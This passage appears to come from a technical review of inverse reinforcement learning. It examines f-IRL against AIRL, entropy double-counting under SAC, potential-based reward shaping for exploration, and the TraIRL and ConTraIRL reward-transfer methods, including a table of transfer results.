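This argument covers fewer cases than it seems to, because the last term of the derivation matters only when the expert acts randomly for some reason other than the entropy bonus that the learner receives. If the expert is soft-optimal at the same temperature as the learner, as the theorem of Fu and colleagues assumes, both sides of the derivation include the bonus and the term cancels. If there are finitely many actions and the expert is deterministic, log π is zero for every action it takes, so the term is zero.

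Counting entropy twice can cause a different problem. AIRL trains the policy on f − log π, which already includes an entropy bonus, and SAC adds another. At an exact match in the two-route example, f is higher for the first route by log 3. One entropy bonus with a weight of 1 gives the correct odds of 3 to 1. A second bonus with α = 1 doubles the weight on entropy and lowers the odds to √3 to 1, about 1.7 to 1, so training would move the policy away from the match. *f-IRL* set α to 1 when it rebuilt AIRL on SAC, but does not say whether it kept the log π term in the reward.

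The experimental evidence is stronger than the theory. Zhang and colleagues tested three changes of maze and two altered ants, one with disabled legs and one with legs twice as long. They compared all four combinations of PPO and SAC for learning the reward and training the new policy, averaging five runs each. Learning the reward with PPO and training the new policy with SAC worked best overall and came close to training on the true reward. Rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly whichever optimiser trained the new policy. The comparison did not include f-IRL.

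They also checked whether the good results depended on a lucky choice of saved reward. After 9 million training steps on the ant, they took five random checkpoints from the next million steps and the final one, and all six rewards transferred well. The f-IRL transfer experiment lacks this check.

The finding affects the two kinds of AIRL baseline differently. AIRL's transfer score of 130.3 came from TRPO, which does not add SAC's entropy bonus, so SAC's harm to the learned reward cannot explain that score. However, AIRL's new policy was also trained with TRPO, while f-IRL's was trained with SAC, which Zhang and colleagues found better at that stage. The optimiser seems to matter little on the true reward, where TRPO scored 315.5 and SAC 320.15. But a learned reward could be harder to optimise, so the choice of optimiser might still account for AIRL's 11-point deficit against f-IRL.

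AIRL's near-zero scores in the same-dynamics benchmarks need another explanation. SAC itself was not the cause, because Zhang and colleagues also ran AIRL on SAC and it imitated experts almost perfectly on four robots, including Hopper and Walker2d. They had far more expert data and updated the policy many times for each discriminator update, whereas *f-IRL* alternated single updates.

There is less reason to expect SAC to degrade the reward in f-IRL, because the method already assumes a soft-optimal policy, and in the locomotion experiments both the expert and the learner trained with SAC at a temperature of 0.2.

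### A learned reward as a guide to exploration

A learned reward can also be useful when the dynamics stay the same but the task changes. *f-IRL* tested this with a point agent in a 6 by 6 room. The agent starts in one corner and has 30 steps to reach a square in the opposite corner for a reward of 1. The square covers only 1/14,400 of the floor. Two squares of the same size in the other corners give 0.1 and serve as distractions. Without the learned reward, SAC always ended up at one of these two.

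To guide the agent, the program used the reward it had learned from the uniform target density as a potential, and added a shaping term to the task reward:

r(s, a, s′) = r_task(s, a, s′) + λ( γ r_prior(s′) − r_prior(s) ).

Here λ sets the strength of the guidance. The learned reward r_prior rises with distance from the starting corner, so the agent gets a small bonus for each step away from that corner, long before it finds a goal. *f-IRL* trained SAC for 270 episodes, the first 100 with random actions, at various values of λ and the temperature α. The paper reports that the f-IRL reward helped over a wider range of settings than the alternatives did, but shows this result only as a colour map.

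The room's layout makes the test easier than it looks. The real goal is the point farthest from the start, about 8.5 units away compared with 6 for the distractions, so a reward that increases with distance leads the agent straight to it. If the real goal had been near the start, the same shaping would have drawn the agent away from it early in training. The experiment shows that the learned reward gives a useful direction in this room, but not that it improves exploration in general.

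*f-IRL* relies on potential shaping to leave the optimal policy unchanged, but that result assumes there is no time limit. In a 30-step episode, the added terms sum to λ( γ³⁰ r_prior(s_30) − r_prior(s_0) ), which depends on where the agent finishes. Unless SAC's critic treats the episode as continuing past the time limit, the agent gets an extra reward for ending far from the start. The real goal in this task is also far from the start, so the extra reward would help.

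### Learning from several bodies

Later work tries to improve transfer by learning from several environments at once. *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States* (Gui and Doshi, 2025) builds its method, TraIRL, on a version of f-IRL that minimises the Wasserstein distance. In its example, the sources are two ants with different pairs of legs disabled, and the target is an ant with a third pair disabled. The legs move differently in each ant, but the torso moves in much the same way, so a reward based on the torso should transfer better than one that also depends on the legs.

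TraIRL searches for such shared features automatically. A single encoder network compresses the state into a few numbers, and a separate decoder for each source environment reconstructs the state from them. A critic then learns to tell expert states from learner states using only these numbers. The reward update is the f-IRL covariance, with the critic's output in place of h_f, computed over an equal mixture of expert and learner trajectories. The reward network still receives the full state, so the compression influences the learned reward but cannot prevent it from depending on the state of the legs.

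Under TraIRL's transfer guarantee, a new policy will be close to the target's expert, in compressed states, if both are close to the source experts. This follows from the triangle inequality. But the condition is demanding, because it assumes that a policy trained on the reward in the new environment behaves like the source experts, which is most of what a transfer guarantee needs to establish.

Gui and Doshi also criticise f-IRL, writing that its claim to generalise lacks theoretical support and that its rewards cannot train new policies from scratch. The results from retraining under the original dynamics and from the disabled ant contradict the second point. The first point is closer to the truth, since the theorem f-IRL borrows requires several assumptions that f-IRL's experiments may not satisfy.

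*ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) considers a harder problem in which the goal can change as well as the body. For example, the learner might see one damaged ant run left and another run forward, then have to make the first ant run forward. ConTraIRL uses separate encoders for the dynamics and the goal. Each encoder learns to give similar outputs for expert states that share its factor, even when the other differs. The reward measures how closely the agent's state resembles the experts' states in both dynamics and goal.

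The tests used four simulated robots, with 44 source combinations and 12 target combinations for the ant. The table gives average returns in the target environments as shares of the expert's return. C-AIRL is a version of AIRL that also receives the dynamics and goal as inputs.

| Method and test | Ant | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TraIRL, new dynamics only | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
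| ConTraIRL, new dynamics only | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| TraIRL, new pairing with goal | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| C-AIRL, new pairing with goal | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| ConTraIRL, new pairing with goal | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

The six baselines do not include f-IRL, so these scores do not show how it would compare. The experiments give the learner much more information than the original ant test did. Hand-written rules label every expert state with one of 20 stages of the behaviour, using quantities such as speed, joint positions and elapsed time. The learner also receives 20% of the states from an expert trajectory in the target environment.

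ConTraIRL needs those target states. On HalfCheetah, its score fell from 0.95 to 0.53 when the learner received 10% of the states, to 0.27 with 5%, and to 0.04 with none. ConTraIRL also trains policies in the target environment while it is still learning the reward, so it is closer to data transfer than to reusing a finished reward. The f-IRL reward, by contrast, recovered almost half of the possible return in the disabled ant without any expert data from that body, although the goal stayed the same.

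Gui and colleagues also tested a simulated robot arm that feeds a person, brings them a drink or scratches an itch while avoiding a pillar. In new combinations of task and pillar position, ConTraIRL succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 31% for the best of the three other methods reported and 4% for TraIRL. Transfer was much less reliable here than in the locomotion tasks, even with demonstrations from the target environment.

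*f-IRL* includes no experiments on physical robots. Guided cost learning, a relative of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, had already worked on real robots. Since f-IRL matched or beat the maximum-entropy method in simulation and used nearly the same settings for every robot, the paper argues that it should be no harder to run on hardware. This is plausible for learning a policy, but it provides little evidence about transfer. A reward learned in a simulator would also have to cope with sensor noise and with states that the simulator never produced, and the disabled ant results suggest that unfamiliar states are already a weak point.
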